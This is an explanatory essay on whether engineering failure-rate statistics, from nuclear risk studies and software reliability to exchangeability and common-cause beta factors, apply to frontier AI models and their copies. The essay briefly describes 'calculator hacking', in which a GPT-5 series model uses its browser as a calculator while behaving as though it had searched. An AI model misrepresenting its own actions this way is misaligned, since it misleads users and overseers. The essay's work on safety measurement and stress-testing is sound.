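# Component Populations and Single AI Models: Whether Failure Rates Apply to a Frontier Model

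## How component failure rates work and what they assume

A failure rate is the number of failures in a group of similar items divided by the items' total use. Engineers use failure rates to forecast how often a pump, valve or relay will break, and they combine the rates of many parts to forecast accidents in power plants. Regulators and AI developers would like comparable numbers for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both call on developers to assess large-scale risks but leave the method largely open.

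A factory builds pumps one at a time, and no two are quite the same, whereas a developer trains an AI model once and then runs a very large number of copies of it. It is not obvious whether those copies are a large sample or a sample of one, so months of good behaviour could be strong evidence about the model or hardly any.

### A failure rate for pumps

Suppose a utility runs 200 pumps of one type for ten years and sees four failures. The exposure, meaning the total use in which a failure could have happened, is 2,000 pump-years. The estimated failure rate is 4 ÷ 2,000 = 0.002 failures per pump-year, or one failure for every 500 pump-years. Pooling the pumps makes it possible to estimate this rate without running any one pump for 500 years. With only four failures, the estimate is imprecise, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.005 failures per pump-year.

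For equipment that is usually idle, such as an emergency pump, engineers count demands instead of hours. Three failures to start in 1,000 attempts give a failure rate of 0.003 per demand. A request to an AI model seems more like a demand than an hour of running.

Engineers can also use component failure rates to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial fault such as a burst pipe, and fault trees, which trace how each safety system could fail to respond. His team filled in the trees with failure data for pumps, pipes and valves and error rates for operators and maintenance crews, and estimated the chance of core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

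A component failure rate is easy to calculate, but it is meaningful only if four conditions hold: the units are similar, they see similar service, the rate stays steady, and someone notices the failures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) shows that Rasmussen's team had to compromise on these conditions. For a precise estimate, an analyst would match components by manufacturer, specifications, failure mode and environment as well as general type. The team mostly matched them by general type alone, and it combined records from the armed forces, NASA, ordinary industry and nuclear plants. It listed separate rates for parts that would have to work in accident conditions.

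The team drew its nuclear data from US plants' reports for 1972, which contained about 700 failures and anomalies. Because the method assumes a constant rate, the team kept only the 17 plants that had operated for the whole year, and only the failures related to safety, which left 303. For each type of component, it then divided the number of failures by the product of the number of plants, the average number of such components in a plant, and the 8,760 hours in a year. The team also complained that plants had kept their histories with little thought of statistics. Unreported failures make the calculated rate lower than the true rate.

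All this pooling made the estimates less precise. The final ranges generally spanned one to two orders of magnitude, which the team accepted because it needed a risk estimate accurate only to about a factor of ten. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later similarly estimated constant failure rates for the major types of valves, using plants' event reports for 1976 to 1978.

According to Jackson and colleagues, failure rates also assume that analysts can list the possible ways of failing in advance. A pump can fail to start, stop running, or leak. But in a setting its developer never considered, a language model can give a wrong answer that looks right. A count of its failures can therefore be no more complete than the list of failures that analysts looked for.

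### Exchangeability

The units have to be similar enough to be exchangeable, which is a weaker requirement than most people expect. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in the first half of the twentieth century. Fortini and Petrone's *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* defines exchangeability as a symmetry in an assessor's probabilities, in which reordering a sequence of observations leaves its joint probability unchanged. For example, someone who regards three pumps as exchangeable bases the probability of an outcome on how many pumps fail, not which ones, and so gives the same probability to "only the first fails", "only the second fails" and "only the third fails".

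De Finetti proved that an unlimited exchangeable sequence behaves like a series of independent trials that share one unknown rate. Write Xᵢ = 1 if unit i fails and 0 if it does not, and let k be the number of failures among the first n units. Then

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dπ(θ)

Here θ is the common failure rate, and π describes how plausible the assessor finds each value of θ before seeing any data. The part inside the integral is the ordinary formula for independent trials with a known rate, and the integral averages it over all possible values of θ. If the sequence went on forever, the observed fraction of failures would converge to θ.

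Exchangeable units can differ from each other. Suppose that 20 of the 200 pumps have a weak casting and nobody knows which ones. The pump numbers give the assessor no reason to expect pump 17 to fail sooner than pump 140, so the assessor can treat all 200 as exchangeable. If the serial numbers then turn out to identify the bad castings, the assessor can no longer do so, though the pumps within each group may still be exchangeable. This is because the assessor has learned something new, even though the pumps are the same as before. Fortini and Petrone stress that exchangeability, in de Finetti's usage, expresses what someone knows and is not a physical property of the things observed.

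Exchangeable units are independent only once the rate is known. *Adversarial and Amiable Inference in Medical Diagnosis, Reliability, and Survival Analysis* (2017) gives an example with two components, each with a survival probability of 1/2. The usual calculation multiplies the two probabilities, giving a 1/4 chance that both survive. But if the components share an unknown survival rate, and every value from 0 to 1 is initially considered equally likely, the chance that both survive is the average of the squared rate, which is 1/3.

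The extra probability arises because the first component's survival is evidence that the shared failure rate is low, which raises the second's probability of survival from 1/2 to 2/3. The probability that both survive is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. More generally, the same starting assumption implies that after k failures in n units, the next unit fails with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). The components are thus correlated even though neither affects the other. This differs from common-cause failure, in which one event disables several units together. Lindley and Singpurwalla (2002), in *On exchangeable, causal and cascading failures*, apply exchangeability to engineering components and use it to distinguish chance from probability. In the pump example, the chance is the unknown rate θ, and the probability is how likely an assessor should currently judge the next pump to fail.

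A failure record is useful only because of this correlation. If an assessor believed the pumps were fully independent, with no unknown rate in common, seeing 199 of them fail would give the assessor no reason to change their estimate for the last one.

However, exchangeability ignores the order of failures. Four failures scattered over ten years lead to the same forecast as four failures in the final month. That is reasonable if nothing changed, but it is a mistake if the supplier switched to a new seal in year nine. An assessor who committed to exchangeability at the start can correct the mistake only by abandoning the assumption.

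### What a record without failures supports

The failures people most want to rule out are usually ones that have not happened yet, but a record without failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand trials without a failure therefore put the failure rate below about 0.003 with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a run of that length without failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

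Rasmussen's team needed its trees because reactors had not run long enough to support its estimate directly. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the study, US reactors of the relevant types had run commercially for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the 3/n rule, that record alone shows only that the core-melt rate was below 0.015 per reactor-year, or about one in 67. The team's estimate was one in 20,000, which is 300 times lower. Supporting it by direct observation would have taken about 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 600 years for the 100 reactors then expected by about 1980. The case for a rate below one in 67 therefore depended on the component data and on the analysts' account of how components combine.

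The 3/n rule depends heavily on the trials being independent. Suppose that 1,000 trials consist of ten groups of 100, and that the members of each group always succeed or fail together. There are then only ten independent trials, a number statisticians call the effective sample size. If no trial fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, compared with the 0.3% given by the naive calculation. The raw count of 1,000 clean results doesn't show whether the trials were independent.

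### Wear-out and design faults

Pumps fail for two broad kinds of reason. One is physical decay. Bearings wear, seals crack and metal corrodes, at a pace that varies between pumps because of small differences in manufacture and use. The failures are therefore spread out over time, and replacing a failed pump with a new one of the same type solves the problem for a while. Failure rates work best for this kind of failure, provided that the analyst checks whether the rate climbs as the pumps age.

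The other is a fault in the design, which engineers call a systematic failure. Suppose the controllers in all 200 pumps have the same wrong setting, which shuts a pump down whenever its room passes 45°C. Over ten mild years, the utility records 2,000 pump-years without a shutdown from this cause. Then a heatwave arrives, and every pump in a room above 45°C stops. Fitting a new pump of the same design does not help. The 2,000 pump-years were also much weaker evidence than they looked, because the rooms had never been hot enough to trigger the fault.

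AI models do not wear out as bearings do, because a trained model consists of numbers, which do not corrode. If a chip running the model breaks, another chip can load the same numbers. The failures people worry about, such as a model deceiving a user or helping with a crime, are therefore much more like the controller's failures than the bearing's.

The analogy needs one adjustment, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can go well nine times and badly the tenth. A design fault in a model is therefore a tendency, shared by every copy, to fail some of the time on certain requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes a mild example called "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator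 while behaving as though it had run a search. The behavior appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers measured it at 35.2 cases per 100,000 responses in the later GPT-5.4. Every copy of GPT-5.4 has this tendency, so there would be no point in looking for defective copies.

### Weights, versions and instances

A trained model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model version is one fixed set of weights together with its safeguards and settings, and changing any of these makes a new version. An instance is one running copy of a version. All instances of a version share the same weights, so a thousand instances have the same design even though they process different conversations.

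Developers sometimes label versions precisely. OpenAI's list of models due for retirement includes gpt-5-2025-08-07, where the date identifies a fixed snapshot. Names such as "GPT-5.2" are less precise. Williams and colleagues mention that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's messages, changed while the models they studied were in service. One product name can therefore cover several versions in the strict sense, and a failure rate published under that name may average over them.

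At least four things could correspond to the pump: a single response, an instance, a version, or a developer's whole series of models. The choice greatly affects how much evidence there is. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, grading the last response in each. Suppose, hypothetically, that none of those responses had contained a particular severe failure. The table gives the resulting 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate for each choice of unit, assuming the units in each row are independent. The 3/n approximation is inaccurate for very small samples, so those rows use the exact formula.

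| Unit | Number in the record | Upper limit from a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Response | About 1.3 million | About 2.3 failures per million responses |
| Instance | No published count | Cannot be calculated |
| Version | 4 | 53% of versions |
| Developer's series | 1 | 95% of series |

Which row applies depends on what is being predicted. The first row is somewhat justified as an estimate of how often the current version will fail next week, if the same kinds of users ask the same kinds of things. The third row is closer to the case of deciding whether to trust a version that does not exist yet, and its four examples without the fault are compatible with more than half of all future versions having it. Pooling across different designs is possible in principle, but it requires an argument that the designs are similar in the way that matters.

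An instance, or running copy of the model, is the most literal counterpart of a pump but probably the least useful unit. Doubling the number of instances increases computing capacity without adding new designs to the sample, and the extra copies add nothing to the record unless they handle more requests or different ones.

### How fast versions replace one another

The pumps in the example had ten years to build up a record, but model versions get much less time. Williams and colleagues studied four deployments: GPT-5, with data from 7 August to 11 November 2025; GPT-5.1, from 12 November to 9 December; GPT-5.2, from 11 December to 31 January 2026; and GPT-5.4, from 12 to 26 March.

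Releases have not slowed since. 9to5Mac lists a GPT-5.3 model that came out two days before GPT-5.4, then GPT-5.5, then three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, initially for a limited set of organisations, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI has since added GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Its competitors also update in small steps, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the rival in the comparisons that The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra*.

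Old versions remain available for a time. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after its release, but software developers could still use it through the company's programming interface (OpenAI, 2026). That access ends on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after release, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. OpenAI will retire GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and advises customers to run representative requests through both the old and new models before switching. This sensible advice implies that the old model's record may not carry over to the new one.

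A short time in service limits the amount of data less for a model than for a pump. A popular model can answer more requests in a day than an emergency pump will get in its lifetime, so even four weeks can yield a very large number of responses. But four weeks is too short for slow failures to surface. If a model writes code with a subtle flaw and nobody runs the affected part until the following year, the failure will come to light after the version has left service, and people may never connect the two.

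Replacing a model can also change the kinds of failure that are possible. Axios reported that OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. This means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Records from earlier models contain little evidence of how a system with that ability behaves.

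Rasmussen's team faced a milder form of the same problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that multiplying one plant's accident probability by 1,000 would not give a valid estimate of the risk from 1,000 reactors in the year 2000, because the calculation assumed that reactors built over the next 25 years would be the same as those of 1975. The team expected newer plants to be safer but declined to give a figure for them. OpenAI, by comparison, went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in thirteen months.

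## The view that every response is a trial with a measurable failure rate

On the most optimistic view, each response is a trial, so a model version that has answered ten million requests has gone through ten million trials. Proponents can accept that every copy shares the same design faults. They argue that which requests the model receives is a matter of chance, so even a fixed design can have a definite failure rate.

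### How a fixed fault produces random failures

Software engineers worked out this argument for conventional programs. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, objected to calling hardware failures "random" and software failures "systematic". "Systematic" accurately describes how a fault causes a failure, because a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone fixes the fault. But nobody knows when a user will next supply such an input, so the failures arrive unpredictably and an assessor needs probabilities to describe them, just as with failures of a worn bearing.

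The pump controllers with the wrong setting work the same way. The setting stays the same while the weather varies, so if a pump room goes above 45°C on one day in 1,000, its controller has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on a day picked at random.

Some faults are triggered by much rarer conditions than others. Littlewood cited records from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up about once in 5,000 years of running. The most easily triggered faults in the same systems would each show up about every 19 months.

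Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, put the argument into mathematical form. Let C(d) = 1 if the program handles input d correctly and 0 if it does not, and let Q(d) be the share of all requests that consist of input d. Then

p = Σ Q(d) × [1 − C(d)]

Here p is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the program fails on a request drawn at random from its actual use. The shares Q(d) make up the operational profile, the mix of requests that the program receives. Suppose a program mishandles exactly three inputs, which account for 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.07% of its requests. Then p is 0.1%, or one in 1,000, although nothing inside the program is random.

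If requests come independently from the same profile, successes and failures behave like tosses of a biased coin. On average, the first failure comes on demand 1/p, which is 1,000 in this example. The 3/n rule applies to a record with no failures. The protection system for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to meet a target of one failure per 1,000 demands. About 3,000 demands without a failure would support that target with 95% confidence, and about 4,600 with 99%.

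These calculations are valid only if the program's output depends solely on the current input, the failure rate stays constant, and someone detects every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood also insist that future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones. Their example is software with a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The developer's records leave that mode out because it isn't part of normal use. If a new customer's inputs occasionally include the combination that switches it on, the software will fail at a rate that couldn't be predicted from the records, even if every other input is the same as before.

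Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, doubt that most real programs meet the conditions. They describe a program that adds one to a stored counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times in a row, then fails because the counter overflows, whatever the input. After those 65,535 successes, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about one in 22,000, although the next run is certain to fail.

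Ladkin and Littlewood account for stored information by using a larger unit. If the software regularly returns to a known starting state, all the inputs between two resets can count as one demand. This works fairly well for a chatbot, with each conversation as a demand, because answering questions does not change the model's weights and a new conversation with no stored memories starts from the same state as the last one. It works much less well for an agent that keeps notes and runs for days, because a single demand might last a week. Daniels and Tudor make the related point that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives little reason to expect one copy to keep working for days.

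### The dispute over software in nuclear plants

When nuclear plants began to replace analog controls with digital ones, engineers had to decide how to treat software failure, because their fault trees required a failure probability for every part that could fail, including the software. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) said that an analyst could estimate this probability from the best available data and from random tests, or assume that the software always fails and design the plant to survive that. An analyst could also abandon probabilistic analysis, which the committee thought impractical.

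Many analysts did none of these. They were reluctant to assign a probability to software failure, so they left software out of the fault tree. The committee pointed out that this amounts to assuming the software never fails, which may make the plant look safer than it is.

The committee acknowledged a controversy among software engineers over whether anyone can accurately assess a failure probability for software, "or even whether software fails randomly". It nevertheless agreed that analysts can use such a probability in a risk assessment to see how much the digital system matters to the plant as a whole. It also agreed that including software failures is better than ignoring them, and recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission require their inclusion. The committee also drew a stronger conclusion, that assigning failure probabilities to software is not substantially different from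 handling other rare events, but one member, the software safety specialist Nancy Leveson, did not concur.

This endorsement is practical, because a rough estimate of the failure rate with a wide uncertainty range is better than implicitly assuming a rate of zero, even if the philosophical question stays open. The same reasoning applies to anyone drawing a fault tree for a hospital or a power grid that relies on a language model, though it doesn't ensure that the estimate is accurate.

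Engineers still disagree about software failure rates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2011 draft *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* reports that a panel of specialists convened for the commission agreed that reliability models can include software failure rates. It also reports that no method had general acceptance, and that published studies often give little information about whether their tests resembled real use. Daniels and Tudor note that the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts statistical testing of software, while the aviation standard DO-178C does not accept software failure rates of this kind.

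Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory then tested the approach on the control system of a test loop in an Idaho research reactor. They took accident scenarios from the reactor's risk assessment, so that the tests would resemble real demands, and ran about 10,000 of them in simulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Minutes of the ACRS DI&C Subcommittee Meeting* (2015) record one case in which the system should have sent a shutdown signal and did not. Engineers reran that case about 100 times and never saw the failure again. One failure in 10,000 trials gives an estimated failure rate of 0.0001 per demand, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.0005.

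At the same meeting, several members of the advisory committee objected that software is deterministic and that the researchers' definition of failure ignored this. The failure that nobody could reproduce is a problem for that objection, because even conventional software can look random to the people testing it. Littlewood had noted that software failures are often hard to repeat because they depend on conditions that are difficult to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing.

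### Chance within a single request

Language models have a more obvious source of randomness. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely pieces. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely piece, which should make the output nearly repeatable.

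The formula needs only a small change to allow for this. Instead of C(d), which is either 0 or 1, each request d has its own failure probability q(d), which can lie anywhere in between. The overall rate is then

p = Σ Q(d) × q(d)

Two very different models can have the same value of p. Suppose model A always fails on 1% of requests and never fails on the rest, while model B fails 1% of the time on every request. An assessor can tell them apart only by sending the same request repeatedly, because collecting one response to each of many different requests would give a failure rate of about 1% for both. The difference matters if each user sends one request 100 times. With model A, 1% of users see only failures and the rest see none. With model B, about 63% of users see at least one failure.

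### Repeating the same prompt

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows its method from stress tests for electronics, in which engineers use heat or vibration to bring out weaknesses sooner. Broadwater used sampling temperature as the stress.

The procedure starts with a fixed set of about 90 prompts, which Broadwater took from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud, privacy violations and weapons. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Another model, GPT-4o mini, labelled each answer as safe, harmful, gibberish or "non-refusal", meaning it did not clearly refuse a harmful request. Broadwater checked 100 of the labels by hand.

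This view treats repeated responses to a prompt like flips of a biased coin. If a prompt produces k failures in N attempts, the estimated failure probability is k/N, and the binomial distribution is used to calculate the uncertainty in that estimate. Five failures in 100 attempts give an estimate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 11%. Averaging the estimates across prompts gives a failure rate for the model.

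Broadwater tested GPT-4o and three smaller models with downloadable weights: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. None of them is a frontier model today. All four failed some of the time, even at temperature 0. The paper gives the most detailed results for two of them, and the difference between their failure rates depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B, per 100,000 responses | GPT-OSS-20B, per 100,000 responses | Ratio |
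|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Also answers that do not clearly refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Broadwater contrasts these rates with a conventional benchmark run that used the same prompts at temperature 0 but collected only three responses to each. The two models looked almost equally safe on that run, scoring 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences in reliability.

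The number of repeats can't fully explain the gap, though. An average over three responses per prompt estimates the same quantity as an average over 100, only with more noise. Applying the benchmark's scoring to the repeated responses gives Gemma about 0.88, and chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large with about 270 responses. The two runs probably differed in some other way, perhaps in how they combined the scores.

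Repeating an individual prompt helps detect occasional failures. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three attempts in a row, so a conventional benchmark will usually record it as safe. Its chance of passing 100 attempts in a row is less than 1%.

Temperature was an unreliable way to stress the models. In a preliminary run with Gemma, the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main comparison, the failure rates of three models barely changed with temperature, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% to 3% as temperature rose. Engineers can expect a circuit board to fail sooner when heated, but researchers can't yet assume that a language model will fail more often at a higher temperature.

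Broadwater describes the independence of the trials as a practical approximation. Repeated responses might be correlated, for example because of a temporary server condition, which would make the confidence intervals too narrow. Broadwater also says that the rates apply only to the conditions tested and that the method does not cover agents with memory or users who adapt to the model.

The choice of prompts is a bigger limitation for forecasting real failures. At temperature 0, Gemma failed about 5.5% of the time on the preliminary prompts and 19.5% on the main set. Most people's requests don't resemble either set. The figure of 19,504 failures per 100,000 responses would describe a service only if its users sent nothing but the 90 prompts in the main set, each equally often.

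### Weighting the results by use

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define a model's reliability as the probability that it completes the next n tasks without a failure, when the tasks are drawn at random from an operational profile, a stated mix of requests. If each task succeeds with probability θ, that reliability is θⁿ. A model that succeeds on 99.9% of tasks therefore has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure.

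Their method, HIP-LLM, works upwards from narrow kinds of task:

1. The assessor divides the model's work into domains, such as coding, and divides each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python exercises. The model attempts N tasks in each subdomain and succeeds on C of them.
2. The assessor estimates a success rate for each subdomain, partly from its own results and partly from the rest of the domain. If μ is the typical success rate in the domain and ν is the weight given to it, the estimate is (C + μν) / (N + ν).
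3. The assessor averages the subdomain rates into a domain rate, and the domain rates into a rate for the whole model. The weights are the shares of each kind of task in the operational profile.
4. The assessor repeats the calculation for every starting assumption that seems reasonable, and reports the lowest and highest results.

Suppose a model succeeds on 18 of 20 tasks in one subdomain, the typical rate in the domain (μ) is 0.8, and ν is 30. The estimate is (18 + 24) / 50 = 0.84, well below the raw 0.90, because 20 tasks are weak evidence. With 1,800 successes in 2,000 tasks, the estimate would be about 0.90. In the full method, μ and ν are also uncertain, and the test results update them.

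The range in the last step comes from doubt about those starting assumptions. An assessor might, for example, accept any typical rate from 0.8 to 0.9 and any weight from 30 to 100. In this simplified version, 18 successes in 20 tasks give a range from 0.82 to 0.90, and 1,800 in 2,000 narrow it to between 0.895 and 0.90. With little data, the width of the range shows how much of the answer came from the assessor's opinion.

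Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on four models, using two coding and two reading benchmarks. Each task began in a fresh session so that earlier tasks could not affect later ones. They had no data on real use, so they set the weights by benchmark size, which made coding 15% of the total and reading 85%.

They then varied the mix within the reading domain. In their results, GPT-4o had a success rate of 0.91 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 0.55 on RACE-H, a set of school reading comprehension questions. If RACE-H questions make up 10% of the reading tasks, its weighted success rate is about 0.87. If they make up 90%, it falls to 0.59. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.90 and 0.84, so the same change lowers its rate only from 0.89 to 0.85.

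This works better as an illustration of the arithmetic than as a finding about GPT-4o, because GPT-4o ranks last of the four models on RACE-H in the table but second in the paper's description of its charts. Either way, the more unevenly a model performs across types of request, the less useful a single failure rate is for predicting any particular user's experience.

HIP-LLM's range can still miss the true success rate if the assumed mix of uses is wrong. In a simulation with a known overall success rate of 0.586, the researchers deliberately replaced the true weights with weights based on dataset size. With the smaller samples, HIP-LLM's central estimates ran from 0.571 to 0.575, below the true value, although some of the error came from chance in the sample. An assessor who is unsure about future use can also enter the weights as uncertain quantities, but still needs some evidence about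 what people will ask.

### From a rate to failures per day

An assessor can estimate the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of responses. At the rate that OpenAI's researchers measured for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, a million similar responses a day would include about 352 cases on average.

The overall failure rate can depend as much on the mix of requests as on the model. Suppose a hypothetical service answers 10 million requests a day and has a different failure rate for each of three types of request. Its mix would change if medical questions grew from 2% of requests to 6%, perhaps because a health insurer had started sending its customers there.

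| Type of request | Failures per million | Share in first mix | Failures per day | Share in second mix | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 2 | 80% | 16 | 76% | 15 |
| Coding | 20 | 18% | 36 | 18% | 36 |
| Medical questions | 500 | 2% | 100 | 6% | 300 |
| Total | | 100% | 152 | 100% | 351 |

The overall failure rate rises from 15 to 35 per million, although nobody has changed the model. An operator who had recorded only the total might conclude that the model had got worse. If failures are independent, the daily count for the first mix would usually fall between about 128 and 176, so a jump to 351 clearly shows that something has changed, but not whether it was the model or its users.

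With a separate rate for each type of request, the operator can recalculate the total for a new mix without testing the model again. This partly solves a problem Littlewood described in 2000, that no available technique could use test results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. The recalculation works only if the requests within each type stay the same. If the insurer's customers are older and ask about drug interactions, the figure of 500 per million may no longer hold.

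A full statement of a failure rate must therefore specify the model version, the mix of requests and the definition of failure. For the invented service, it would be that this version, with these safeguards and settings, gives a dangerously wrong answer to about 15 of every million requests it currently receives. One can accept that claim without believing that the copies are separate designs or that the next version will behave the same way. Daniels and Tudor hold that a reliability claim is valid only for the version tested, so a new version means starting the test again. In its deployment simulation, OpenAI uses a new model to regenerate replies to past conversations to try to estimate the new version's rate before release.

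The claim also applies only to failures common enough to appear in the record or the tests, and only if the trials are not too strongly correlated. Within those limits, a failure rate per response is a reasonable basis for deciding how many human reviewers a service needs or which of two models to use for a job. Attackers choose their inputs, so a rate averaged over ordinary requests does not measure how often a model will fail against them.

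## The view that a model is one design whose copies share its faults

Every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same faults. Running a million copies gives users far more chances to run into those faults, but it still tests only one design. People who see a model as a single design conclude that a long record without failures is weak evidence that the design is sound, however many copies produced it.

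Small differences between pumps limit how many of them one problem can stop. If 20 of 200 pumps have a weak casting, the other 180 keep running when those castings crack. Copies of a model don't vary in this way, so a request that makes one copy fail could make the others fail too.

### The same average with very different outcomes

Suppose a million copies of a model are in service, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure this year. In case A, the copies fail independently. In case B, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a shared fault makes all of them fail, and otherwise none fail.

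| | Case A: independent failures | Case B: one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | About 32 | About 31,600 |
| Chance of no failures | Less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴ | 99.9% |
| Chance that every copy fails | Effectively zero | 0.1% |

With n copies and a failure probability of p, the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)) in case A and n√(p(1 − p)) in case B, which is 1,000 times larger here. An operator in case A can expect roughly 900 to 1,100 failures a year and hire people to deal with them. In case B, the average of 1,000 doesn't help the operator plan, because either no copies fail or all million do.

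A year without failures is also much weaker evidence in case B. If the copies fail independently, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below three in a million. But if either all of them fail or none do, the year counts as only one trial, and even a design with a 50% chance of failing everywhere would get through it half the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the annual chance of a shared failure is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without a failure, and adding copies would not reduce that time.

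An assessor can treat the copies as exchangeable in both cases, because their labels carry no information, so exchangeability can't settle which case applies. The cases differ in π, the part of de Finetti's formula that describes which failure rates the assessor finds plausible. In case A, π puts all its weight on a rate of 0.001. In case B, it puts 99.9% of its weight on a rate of 0 and 0.1% on a rate of 1, so an assessor who sees one copy get through the year knows that the other 999,999 did too.

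The same model can have both kinds of failure. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 appeared as scattered incidents, much as in case A, and OpenAI's researchers could measure its rate. That measurement provides almost no evidence about whether the same weights also contain a fault that would show up everywhere at once.

### Common causes and the beta factor

Nuclear engineers have dealt with a milder version of case B for fifty years. A plant installs two emergency pumps so that one can take over if the other fails, but a single cause, such as a flood or a bad batch of oil, can stop both. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the first guidance on modelling such events to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

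A simple method uses the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a cause it shares with its partners. If each of two pumps fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence. With p = 0.001 and no shared causes, both pumps fail with probability 0.000001. If a tenth of failures have shared causes, the probability is 0.0001 + 0.0000008, or about 0.0001, which is about 100 times higher.

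Adding more pumps doesn't solve the problem:

| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail, β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

On the single-design view, β is close to 1 for copies of a model that receive the same request. A company would then gain little from having a second copy check the first copy's work when the error comes from the weights. But each copy's word choice is usually partly random, so β could be well below 1 for mistakes the model makes only occasionally.

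The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has to decide which components to treat as likely to fail together, and it usually groups those that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Much the same similarities justify pooling components to calculate a failure rate. Copies of a model are as alike as units can be, and the more alike units are, the stronger the case for pooling them and the weaker the case for assuming that they fail independently.

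Software brought nuclear plants closer to case B. Safety systems often have several redundant channels. In *A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience*, Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues (2006) point out that if all the channels run the same software, a software failure disables them all. They found 113 reports of software failures at US nuclear plants from 1984 to 2005. In 29 of these (26%), one failure was linked to others, and another 13 reports were too vague to show whether this was so.

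That 26% is a share of reported events, not of each unit's failures, so it isn't an estimate of β. Most of the 113 events had little effect on safety, and Chu and colleagues note that a plant may have other systems that can do the same job. A backup protects against a shared software fault much better if it has a different design.

### When one failure leads to another

Copies with a shared fault can fail together without affecting one another. Units can also fail together because the first failure puts more strain on the rest, as when one power line goes down and its neighbours must carry its load. Lindley and Singpurwalla divided failures of this second kind into causal and cascading failures. Their narrow use of "causal" excludes common-cause failure.

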